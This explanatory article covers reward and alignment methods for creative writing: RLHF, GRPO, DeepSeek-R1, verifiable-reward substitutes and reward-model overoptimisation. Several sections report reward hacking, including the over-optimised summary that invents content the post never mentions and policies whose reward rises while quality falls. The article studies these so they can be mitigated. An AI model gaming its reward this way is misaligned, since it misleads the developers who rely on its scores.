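# Choosing reward and alignment methods for subjective tasks such as creative writing

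## How language models are trained with a reward

Companies train language models in stages. In the later stages, the model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward, and the method is called reinforcement learning. It is easiest to apply when a computer can tell a right answer from a wrong one, so it is easier to use for "What is 17 × 24?" than for "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter meant for someone else."

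A training program can score the arithmetic with a line or two of code that finds the last number in the response, compares it with 408, and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The story has no stored answer to compare with. The program could count the words or check that a lighthouse and a letter appear, but neither check separates a good story from a dull one.

### From predicting text to earning a reward

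Training starts with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) at every position in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that is prompted with "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more questions about capitals, because that seems to be the pattern.

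Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The training task is still next-token prediction, but the text now consists of prompts with good responses, so the model learns to answer. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, used roughly 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million.

For this kind of imitation, the developer has to supply the text that the model should imitate, and the model improves by matching it token by token. Reinforcement learning marks some whole responses as better than others and shows the model what to avoid, which imitation does not do.

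In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. For a prompt x, the policy assigns every possible response y a probability, written π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training. The reward r(x, y) is usually a single number for the whole rollout, so a story with a strong opening and a weak ending gets one score that doesn't indicate which part was better.

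### The objective, and what beta does

Most of the methods used on language models maximise some version of one quantity:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a statistical distance between the two models, and it is zero when they are identical. It can be estimated by sampling responses from the policy, taking the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and averaging the results.

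β sets how heavily training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model even where other responses would score higher, while a small β lets it move far away for a little extra reward. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the ideal solution, which amounts to multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and then rescaling them to add up to one. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two stories, and one scores a point higher. The ideal policy writes the higher-scoring story 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1.

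The penalty helps preserve the abilities a model has before fine-tuning, which unchecked optimisation can damage. It also helps limit reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without writing any better. This can happen because the reward is often an imperfect measure of quality. Where a program computes the reward exactly, developers sometimes omit the penalty. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, set the penalty's weight, β, to zero when they trained base models to follow instructions that code can check.

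### Turning comparisons into scores

People can read two versions of the lighthouse story and say which they prefer, even though there is no correct score to look up. As Lambert points out, telling a better response from a worse one is much easier than writing a good one. A preference pair records this choice as two responses to one prompt, with a label marking the one the reader preferred. The label only ranks the two responses against each other, so both may be poor.

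The usual way to get from pairs to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that also serves to estimate the strength of sports teams from their results. It gives each response a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's score is 1 point higher, A's chance is 73%. It rises to 88% with a 2-point difference and 95% with a 3-point difference. Because the predictions depend only on the difference, adding ten to every score changes none of them, and a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

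A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs this score. For each preference pair, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower, so the pairs it ranks wrongly affect training most. After enough pairs (InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts), the reward model can score text that no person has read, and a policy can train against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

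Under Bradley–Terry, each response has a single strength that is the same for every reader. This assumption matters a good deal for fiction. If half of all readers prefer story A and half prefer story B, the formula gives the two stories equal strength, whether everyone finds them about equal or A delights one half of the readers and bores the other.

### How GRPO uses the scores

A developer who has a reward still needs a rule for updating the policy. A common choice is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. For each prompt, GRPO works as follows.

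1. Sample a group of rollouts from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 per question.
2. Score each rollout.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score. The result is the rollout's advantage.

Say the policy writes four lighthouse stories and they score 5.5, 6, 7 and 7.5. The average is 6.5, so the advantages are −1, −0.5, +0.5 and +1. The update makes the tokens of the last two stories more likely and those of the first two less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Every token in a story gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a clumsy sentence or a good one.

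The original version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Lambert describes a later variant that omits this step because dividing gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the rollouts score alike. The variant's formula is A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G), where G is the group size.

GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so it ignores the absolute level of the scores, as Bradley–Terry does. *DeepSeekMath* gives this as a reason the algorithm suits reward models trained on comparisons. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a drawback of the subtraction. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This happens in arithmetic when a problem is so easy that all the answers are right, or so hard that all are wrong. It would also happen in fiction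 with a scorer that gives every competent draft seven out of ten.

The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a second trained network instead of the group average. This network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. It is usually about as big as the policy, and it is hard to train well when the only real score comes at the last token. GRPO saves memory by removing the value model.

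### In what sense writing is subjective

This training process does not depend on the subject. GRPO uses a numerical reward in the same way whether it comes from an answer key or a literary critic. The difficulty is in obtaining that reward. According to *StoryAlign* (2026), right-or-wrong feedback works well for mathematics and programming because they have clear answers, whereas writing has no standard solution.

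Part of the problem is that very different responses can all be good. Every correct way of multiplying 17 by 24 gives 408, but good stories about a lighthouse can end differently. A program that compared each draft with one model story would give low scores to most of the other good ones.

Readers also disagree, sometimes widely. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of stories, each pair written to the same premise by two models from the same company. Two readers agreed on which story they preferred overall 51.9% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Careless reading is a poor explanation, because most of the readers judged consistently. Some relied on how engaging and authentic a story felt, while others weighed several qualities more evenly. All seven also made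 the same choice on three pairs where one story was clearly better.

The sample was small, with seven students from one university, and the stories were close in quality. Earlier ratings on the same scale were much more reliable, but those stories ranged from weak to strong. In GRPO, the rollouts in a group are normally close in quality because they all come from one policy answering one prompt. Readers may therefore often disagree on the comparisons needed for training.

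Larger collections of ratings suggest that readers disagree in consistent patterns. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) pooled five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 annotators, and found two broad profiles of readers. One group, mostly non-experts, cared about readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, cared about theme, rhetorical variety and how emotions shift over the story. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026), readers largely agreed about the stories with the highest average ratings but disagreed about those in the middle, so a score of around 4.5 often reflected divided opinion rather than a mediocre story. A developer who averages such ratings into one reward is therefore choosing a compromise between readers, even if unintentionally.

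Finally, the quality of creative writing depends on the whole text. *DeepSeekMath* experimented with scoring solutions one reasoning step at a time, which is sensible for mathematics, where a step is either valid or not. But a story's closing line works because of everything before it, and scoring each sentence separately would miss that effect.

### The parts of a writing task that a program can check

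A request for a story often includes objective conditions, such as being under 500 words, having three sections, or containing the word "salt". *VerIF* (2025) calls these hard constraints and uses code to check length, format and keywords, while a language model checks soft constraints such as style. Pyatkin and colleagues built a benchmark of 58 constraints, each checked by a short Python function. One requires two declarative sentences for every question.

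Training on such checks improves a model's ability to follow constraints but can make its general responses worse. Starting from a version of Tülu 3, Pyatkin and colleagues raised the score on their benchmark from 25.5 to 44.6, but the same model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat responses, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. Many models prioritize the recipe and break the constraint, whereas models trained on the checks tend to satisfy the constraint but write a worse recipe. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a reward from a preference model to counter this.

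### Three sources of reward

A developer training a model to write can get the reward from a program, a model of human preference, or a judge given criteria.

When a program computes the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is exact and takes little compute, and a developer can change it by editing the code. For a story, though, a program can check little beyond the hard constraints.

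Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model trained on preference pairs. This model can learn to recognize qualities that nobody has managed to put into words. However, its standards are encoded in its weights, so no one can read them, and changing them generally means collecting new comparisons and training again.

The judge is usually a language model working from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the basic form of the reward as a weighted sum of the response's scores on each criterion. If the stories come out too sentimental, the developer can rewrite a criterion or change its weight. The judge's ratings may still differ from people's. The story-pair study also used an automatic judge, which scored each story on five written qualities and which the researchers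 had tuned to match earlier human ratings. Each pair had one story from a model trained for step-by-step reasoning and one from a model without that training. The judge favoured the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, but human readers gave those stories 55.2% of their votes.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of readers' taste fits into a rubric, using real-world verdicts such as votes, prizes and editors' selections. It compared predictions from programs and written criteria with those of a model trained directly on the texts and verdicts. Together, the programs and criteria recovered 57% of the preference that the trained model could predict for stories a crowd had voted on, and all of it for best-of lists, which editors or judges choose.

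## DeepSeek-R1 and the search for checkable rewards in writing

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It became the best-known example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called it "quite influential". DeepSeek described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and Nature published a version that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The method worked very well for mathematics and code. For writing, DeepSeek used a learned reward model instead, and used it sparingly. Several groups have since looked for a way to check stories that works as well as an answer key does for arithmetic.

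### Training on right answers

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because its researchers suspected that imitating human solutions would keep the model from finding better ones.

The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for format. A program computed the accuracy reward. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and the program gave 1 if it matched the stored answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the program ran the model's code against tests. The model earned the format reward by placing its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer. Neither part depended on the quality of the reasoning.

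At each training step, the policy answered 32 questions 16 times each, and GRPO compared the 16 answers to each question. Over 10,400 steps, this produced about 5.3 million scored answers. The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.001), and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from its starting point.

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average for human competitors. Its responses also grew longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start, although checking its work increased the model's reward only by helping it get more answers right. Newer models score much higher, but R1-Zero is still the clearest demonstration of how much a model can learn from a simple check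 of its answers.

A small example shows where the learning comes from. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at 17 × 24 and two of them reach 408. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The update therefore pushes three times as hard on each correct attempt as on each wrong one. (DeepSeek also divided by the standard deviation, here 0.43. That changes the advantages to +1.73 and −0.58 but leaves their ratio the same.)

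Suppose the policy writes eight stories about the lighthouse keeper, and the only check is that each has fewer than 500 words. If all eight pass, the average reward is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0, so the policy learns nothing, even if one story is moving and another is full of clichés. If two of the stories ran over the limit, the policy would learn only about length, and it would stop learning once it could reliably stay under the limit.

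### What DeepSeek did for writing

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. To make DeepSeek-R1, the model it released for general use, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with the rule-based checks. It then fine-tuned again on about 800,000 responses. About 200,000 of these covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, so the training taught writing mainly through imitation.

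DeepSeek then ran a second round of reinforcement learning that included 66,000 general prompts, among them creative writing, editing and role-play. No program could score the responses, so DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 preference pairs. An earlier DeepSeek model acted as the judge, comparing each pair four times with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long ones.

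The judge model's instructions put helpfulness, relevance and concision first and mentioned creativity and novelty only "when needed". A network trained to reproduce that model's judgments would therefore have scored stories by criteria that had little to do with fiction.

DeepSeek used this reward in only the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because longer training led to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a graph of one such run, in which the reward keeps rising while the model's results on competitive programming problems fall. A similar decline in the quality of the stories would have been much harder to notice, because writing has no exact measure like the one for programming.

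Still, this round of training raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 62.1 to 87.6 and on ArenaHard, another test of general responses, from 75.6 to 92.3. Its AIME score barely changed. LLM judges score both general tests, so the gains partly reflect those judges' preferences, but a few hundred steps of training with an imperfect reward clearly changed how the model answered. DeepSeek concluded that dependable rewards are difficult to build for tasks such as writing, and that large-scale reinforcement learning remains an open problem for them.

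### When a checkable reward works

RLVR suits tasks that are hard to do and easy to check. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, where solving the puzzle takes many attempts but checking a finished grid is easy. A check can work as a reward only if it is almost never wrong, takes few resources to run, and still matches the developer's goal after the policy has optimised hard against it.

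Errors matter because the update treats every reward as correct. If the program wrongly accepts one of the eight attempts at 17 × 24, that attempt becomes more likely, just as a right one would. Comparing a number with an answer key rarely goes wrong, but proofs are harder to check, so DeepSeek left them out of its training data. Code needed good tests. For thousands of competition problems, DeepSeek had a model write candidate tests, threw out the ones that known correct programs failed, and kept those that caught faulty programs.

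A story's word count can be checked as reliably as an answer against a key, but its quality can't. When two readers in the story-pair study disagreed, there was no stored answer to show which one was wrong. In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2026) give this lack of a ground truth as the reason that rule-based rewards cannot transfer directly to long-form writing.

The volume of stories to score is less of an obstacle. Reading 5.3 million stories at five minutes each would take a person more than 200 years of full-time work. A reward model or LLM judge can score them in a practical amount of time, though this takes far more computing than comparing two numbers.

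The third condition is the hardest to meet in writing. A policy that correctly answers thousands of varied problems has almost certainly become better at mathematics, because there are few other ways to get so many right. But a policy can pass every check on a story's length and keywords without writing any better, and optimising harder for those checks can make the writing worse, as it did with the tiramisu recipe.

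### Turning a preference into an exam question

Preference data records which of two responses an annotator preferred, so a program can check whether a model picks the same one. Zhang, Ding and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu (2025) used this to create a checkable reward for writing in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*. They showed the policy a prompt and two existing responses in random order, let it reason about them, and had it answer A or B. The policy received a reward of 1 if its choice matched the annotator's and 0 otherwise. The team made about 20,000 such questions from existing preference data and removed those that the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time.

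The policy writes no stories in this exercise. The hope is that a model that has learned to tell better responses from worse ones will use that skill when it plans its own. Training on the questions alone made the model's responses very short, which makes sense when it can earn the full reward with a single letter. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding ordinary RLHF on about a thousand general prompts. The model wrote full responses to these prompts, and a reward model scored them. This second reward had a weight of 0.1.

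They compared the combined method with RLHF on about 20,000 general prompts. These are the scores on Creative Writing V3, a creative writing benchmark:

| Starting model | Before training | RLHF | Multiple choice with a little RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 55.60 | 69.52 | 75.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.70 | 52.48 | 53.45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 53.05 | 57.68 | 57.40 |

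The first two are reasoning models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on R1's outputs. The third does not reason at length before answering, and the new method did no better on it than RLHF. This fits the idea that the questions improve the model's reasoning before it writes a response. Responses were about as long after training with the new method as after RLHF, so the 14B model's higher score does not come simply from writing more.

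The contribution of the multiple-choice questions is harder to determine. RLHF alone accounts for about 14 points of the 14B model's 20-point gain, and the best result used both rewards. Training the same model on the multiple-choice pairs with DPO gave only 58.28, so the preference data alone does not explain the result. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DPO did poorly because other models had written the responses in the pairs.

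The program checks the choice exactly, but a "right" choice is only one that matches an annotator's preference. If the annotator preferred the more sentimental story, that story is the correct answer. A policy can also get half the questions right by guessing. To train for a different taste, a developer would have to relabel the pairs or find new ones, as with a reward model.

### Predicting the real next chapter

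Published novels provide a different kind of reference answer, because the author has already written the next chapter. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) rewarded a model for plans that make that chapter easier to predict. They used 30 books published in or after 2024, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them, and trained on 1,004 chapters from 22 of them.

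For each chapter, the policy receives a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the plot so far, notes on the three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the current one. The synopsis for one chapter of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods* includes the line "Peter tells Carl that his son is missing." The policy reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan for the chapter without ever seeing the chapter itself.

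A frozen copy of the starting model then measures how predictable the real chapter is, once with the plan and once without it. The measure is perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the actual words a higher probability. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The plan's improvement is

I = [1 − (perplexity with the plan ÷ perplexity without it)] × 100

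If a plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.7, then I = 1.5%. Gurung and Lapata turned this percentage into a reward in steps:

| Improvement I | Reward |
|---|---|
| below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to below 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to below 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

The thresholds are low because a plan has only a small effect on the probability of each word in a long chapter. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model's plans made the real chapters very slightly harder to predict on average. After GRPO training, its plans lowered the perplexity of unseen chapters by between 0.6% (historical fiction) and 1.7% (science fiction).

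The frozen model wrote new chapters from the plans, and people who worked in creative writing compared them with chapters from other versions. They preferred the trained version to the model without any plan 76.5% of the time, and to the model with untrained plans 64.7% of the time. Each comparison had only 20 judgements, so the second figure could easily be due to chance. The preference over the model without a plan was strong for creativity (81.2%) and language (80%) but close to even for plot and character. Fine-tuning directly on the real chapters produced repetitive text that readers disliked.

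The reward loosely tracks readers' preferences, with a correlation of 0.33 across 60 comparisons (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). In early tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapter to anything the models wrote. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) later used the same task and reward.

The reward measures how well a plan anticipates one author's decisions, as judged by a fairly small language model. This is a sensible signal to learn from, because published authors usually make better decisions than a 7-billion-parameter model. But a plan for an equally good chapter in which Peter keeps the news from Carl would score poorly. Because the reward trains only the planning, the prose still has the frozen model's style. A developer can steer the method by choosing different books, which is a rather imprecise way to get, say, less sentimental endings.

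### Checking the requirements in the prompt

Writing prompts often include requirements, and a developer could base the reward entirely on these. A program can check only the hard constraints, such as a word limit, so in *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to judge requirements of every kind, including content, style, format and length.

The training pairs were made without asking anyone for a preference. For example, a prompt might request a lighthouse story with a humorous tone, two metaphors and a final line of dialogue. A model writes one response to the full prompt and another to a version with some of the requirements deleted. The first response should usually be a better answer to the full prompt, so it becomes the preferred one in the pair. The reward model then learns from these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The labels cost very little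 to make, but they will sometimes be wrong, since the model may end a story in dialogue even when the prompt doesn't require it.

To test the reward model, Ren and colleagues had it rank five responses to each prompt, written to miss between zero and four of the requirements. The test set held 2,750 responses, 550 for each number of missing requirements. The model's rankings matched the expected order about as well as human annotators' rankings did, with correlations of 94.6 and 95.7 out of 100. But the annotators were told to put the requirements ahead of general impressions such as fluency and coherence, so the agreement shows that the model can recognise whether a response follows its prompt, not whether it is well written.

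Training a policy against this reward with GRPO improved its scores on WritingBench, a benchmark of 1,239 writing tasks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 57.0 to 64.4 overall, and from 53.0 to 59.0 on literature and art. The same model reached 62.1 when trained with rewards from an LLM judge and 61.2 with a general-purpose reward model. Qwen3-8B, which started at 74.9, gained only 1.3 points.

The training helped more with more mechanical requirements. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved by 11.7 points on length, 8.1 on format and 6.3 on style. Style requirements matter most for fiction, but a story can meet them without being well written. For example, two bad metaphors satisfy a requirement for "at least two metaphors".

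Ren and colleagues describe this as training with verifiable rewards, but the check is a neural network that estimates whether a response meets the requirements. A policy could learn to exploit the network's mistakes, as it could with any reward model. The reward also provides little basis for preferring a good story to a dull one when both do everything the prompt requests, which is why other methods combine a constraint check with a separate score for quality. The advantage of this method is control, because a developer who wants shorter paragraphs or less sentiment can ask for that in the prompt and use the same reward model to score the result, without collecting new comparisons from readers.

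### How far substitutes can go

All three methods raised writing scores, which is a good argument against drawing a sharp line between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them. Checks have limits in mathematics and programming too. A sum is easy to check because somebody prepared the answer, a set of tests covers only some of the ways a program can fail, and DeepSeek had to leave out proofs. Every reward can therefore be seen as a substitute for what the developer wants, and some substitutes are closer than others. For writing, developers have to decide how close a check must be to be worth using.

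That argument is right, but the difference in degree is large, and it limits how long a developer can safely train. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps against rules but stopped after 400 steps against its reward model. The writing experiments were small by comparison. Ren and colleagues sampled five responses for each of 13,221 prompts, or about 66,000 in one pass through the data, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. The three teams' results show that a substitute can help at first. They provide much less evidence about whether it would keep helping under the kind of optimisation that made R1-Zero good at mathematics, and the very short responses in the multiple-choice experiment suggest that problems can start early.

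The evidence for better writing is also weaker than the scores suggest. Of the three teams, only Gurung and Lapata based their main results on human readers, and they had 20 judgements per comparison. Benchmarks such as WritingBench score a response partly on how well it follows instructions, so a model trained to follow instructions has an advantage whether or not its stories are more enjoyable.

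The choice of reward depends on what is wrong with the model's stories. If they miss many of the prompt's requirements, a reward for meeting those requirements addresses the fault directly. If the plots wander, training the model to plan like published authors may help. But if the stories follow the prompt and are well planned but lifeless, none of these checks measures the problem, and the developer needs readers' judgments of them.

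## OpenAI's summarisation experiments with a learned reward model

In 2020 OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using people's choices between summaries as the measure of quality. Two accurate summaries can leave out different things, and which is better is partly a matter of taste, so summarisation, like fiction, has no single correct answer. OpenAI had already tried learning from human preferences on a smaller scale, but this experiment made the case for using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on such tasks, and OpenAI later used the same method to train InstructGPT. The experiment also showed the effects of training against a learned reward for too long.

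### From comparisons to a reward

Many Reddit users end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). OpenAI used these posts and summaries as its dataset. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes four steps.

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model to imitate the users' own TL;DRs. This model is the starting policy and also the reference model.
2. Show people a post with two summaries and ask which is better. OpenAI collected about 65,000 of these comparisons.
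3. Train a reward model on the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Train the policy with PPO. It wrote a million summaries, and the reward model scored each one.

In the last step, the policy's reward for a summary y of a post x was

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The second term is the KL penalty, applied to one summary at a time. Suppose the reward model scores a summary 2.0, and the policy is 22,000 times as likely to write it as the reference model. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so with β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.5 and the policy receives 1.5. A summary that both models were equally likely to write would keep its full score.

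OpenAI worked hard to get good labels. In its previous project, labellers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, and the models trained on those ratings wrote summaries that were no better. This time it hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour instead of by the summary, and answered their questions in a chat room and on video calls. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

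Even careful readers with a shared definition of quality disagreed about roughly a quarter of the pairs. Their agreement was still far higher than the near-chance agreement in the story-pair study, although those stories were close in quality and their readers had no shared definition.

### How good the summaries were

Labellers compared each model's summary with the one the Reddit user had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model about nine times as large, trained only by imitation, and 70% for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback.

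The imitation model learned to write like Reddit users, including their faults. Training on comparisons let the smaller model produce better text than it had first learned to imitate. This is the main attraction of RLHF for fiction.

Some of the gain came from length. The labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models came to write summaries as long as the limit allowed. When OpenAI controlled for length, the share of comparisons won by the 6.7-billion-parameter model fell from 70% to 65%, so length explains about a quarter of its lead over 50%.

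The rest of the model's advantage seems to reflect real skill at summarising. Without further training, it also summarised news articles, and labellers rated those summaries above the human-written reference summaries once OpenAI controlled for length. But labellers gave its Reddit summaries 7 out of 7 overall only 45% of the time.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

OpenAI then tested how hard it could optimise against the reward model. It trained several policies with different values of β and asked labellers to judge their summaries. Moderate optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the predicted reward kept rising, but labellers liked the summaries less. The best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written ones. Policies that scored much higher than that had usually exploited an error in the reward model rather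 than learned to summarise better.

In one post, a 28-year-old man who surfs and snowboards asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. The normally trained model's summary says more or less that. The over-optimised model's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", then mentions harm to his academic progress, and ends with a profanity-filled demand to change a "policy". The post doesn't mention logistical reasons, academic progress or a policy, but the reward model gave this kind of text a high score.

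This is reward hacking, because the reward rose while the quality it was meant to measure fell. It can happen without any intention to cheat, since PPO makes any high-scoring text more likely. A closely related term, overoptimisation, means training past the point where true quality peaks.

Bad fiction of this kind is harder to spot than the gymnastics summary, because a quick reader could mistake its faults for ambition. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) corrects a preference reward model by adding written penalties as faults appear during training. Its penalties for creative writing cover characters who trade dramatic lines that contradict one another, stories that continue through several epilogues after they have effectively ended, and invented societies that exist to deliver one lesson about emotion.

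### The shape of the curve

Measuring overoptimisation precisely takes a huge number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large reward model in place of people. This 6-billion-parameter "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the pairs, optimised policies against the smaller models, and used the gold model's scores as the measure of the policies' true quality.

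They describe the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL distance between the trained policy and the starting one. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the policy stays as it is, writes n responses, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. There the curve was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

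In these formulas, α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted to the results. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty, which is also written β. Roughly, α measures how quickly quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

Here is the reinforcement learning curve with α = 1 and β = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration. Reward is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores, and the starting policy's average reward is 0.

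| d | KL distance (d²) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | −0.32 |

The curve climbs steeply, flattens, and then falls until the policy is worse than it was before training. Its slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. With these constants, log d = 1 and the peak is at d = 2.72. Any KL distance from 4 to 16 gives at least 90% of the best result, so on this curve a developer would not need to stop at exactly the right moment. The score from the smaller reward model keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so it does not show when the peak has passed.

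For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 drafts. Picking from more drafts than that would, on average, give a worse one.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to the policy moving away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random errors in the reward model cannot easily explain the fall. If each score were the true quality plus ordinary noise, choosing high scores would still raise quality, though more slowly than the score, because it would partly select for lucky errors.

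### How much optimisation the labels will support

With a better reward model, true reward peaks higher and at a greater KL distance from the initial policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, both larger reward models and more comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL distance at which true reward peaked.

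Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance the developer allows. If K is smaller than log M, the developer is leaving some improvement unused. If it is much larger, the extra distance mostly gives the policy room to exploit errors. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL distance, since that is the logarithm of 10.

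Under this rule, improvement grows slowly with the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested that range with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and the formula fitted well. However, they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the KL values from this experiment don't carry over directly to a training run.

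### What a developer can change without new labels

For a developer who has a reward model for stories but can't afford more comparisons, the easiest setting to change is the strength of the KL penalty. A stronger penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is more reliable, but it also preserves more of the reference model's dull tendencies. Finding a good value means training several policies, and in 2020 one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days.

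Stopping training earlier may work as well as a stronger KL penalty, with less compute. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold reward at a given KL distance stayed the same. The penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds, a developer can run training once with a weak penalty, save copies of the policy along the way, and choose the best. The reward model can't identify the best copy, so for stories the developer needs a few readers or an independent judge. This method saves training labels but still requires human judgment.

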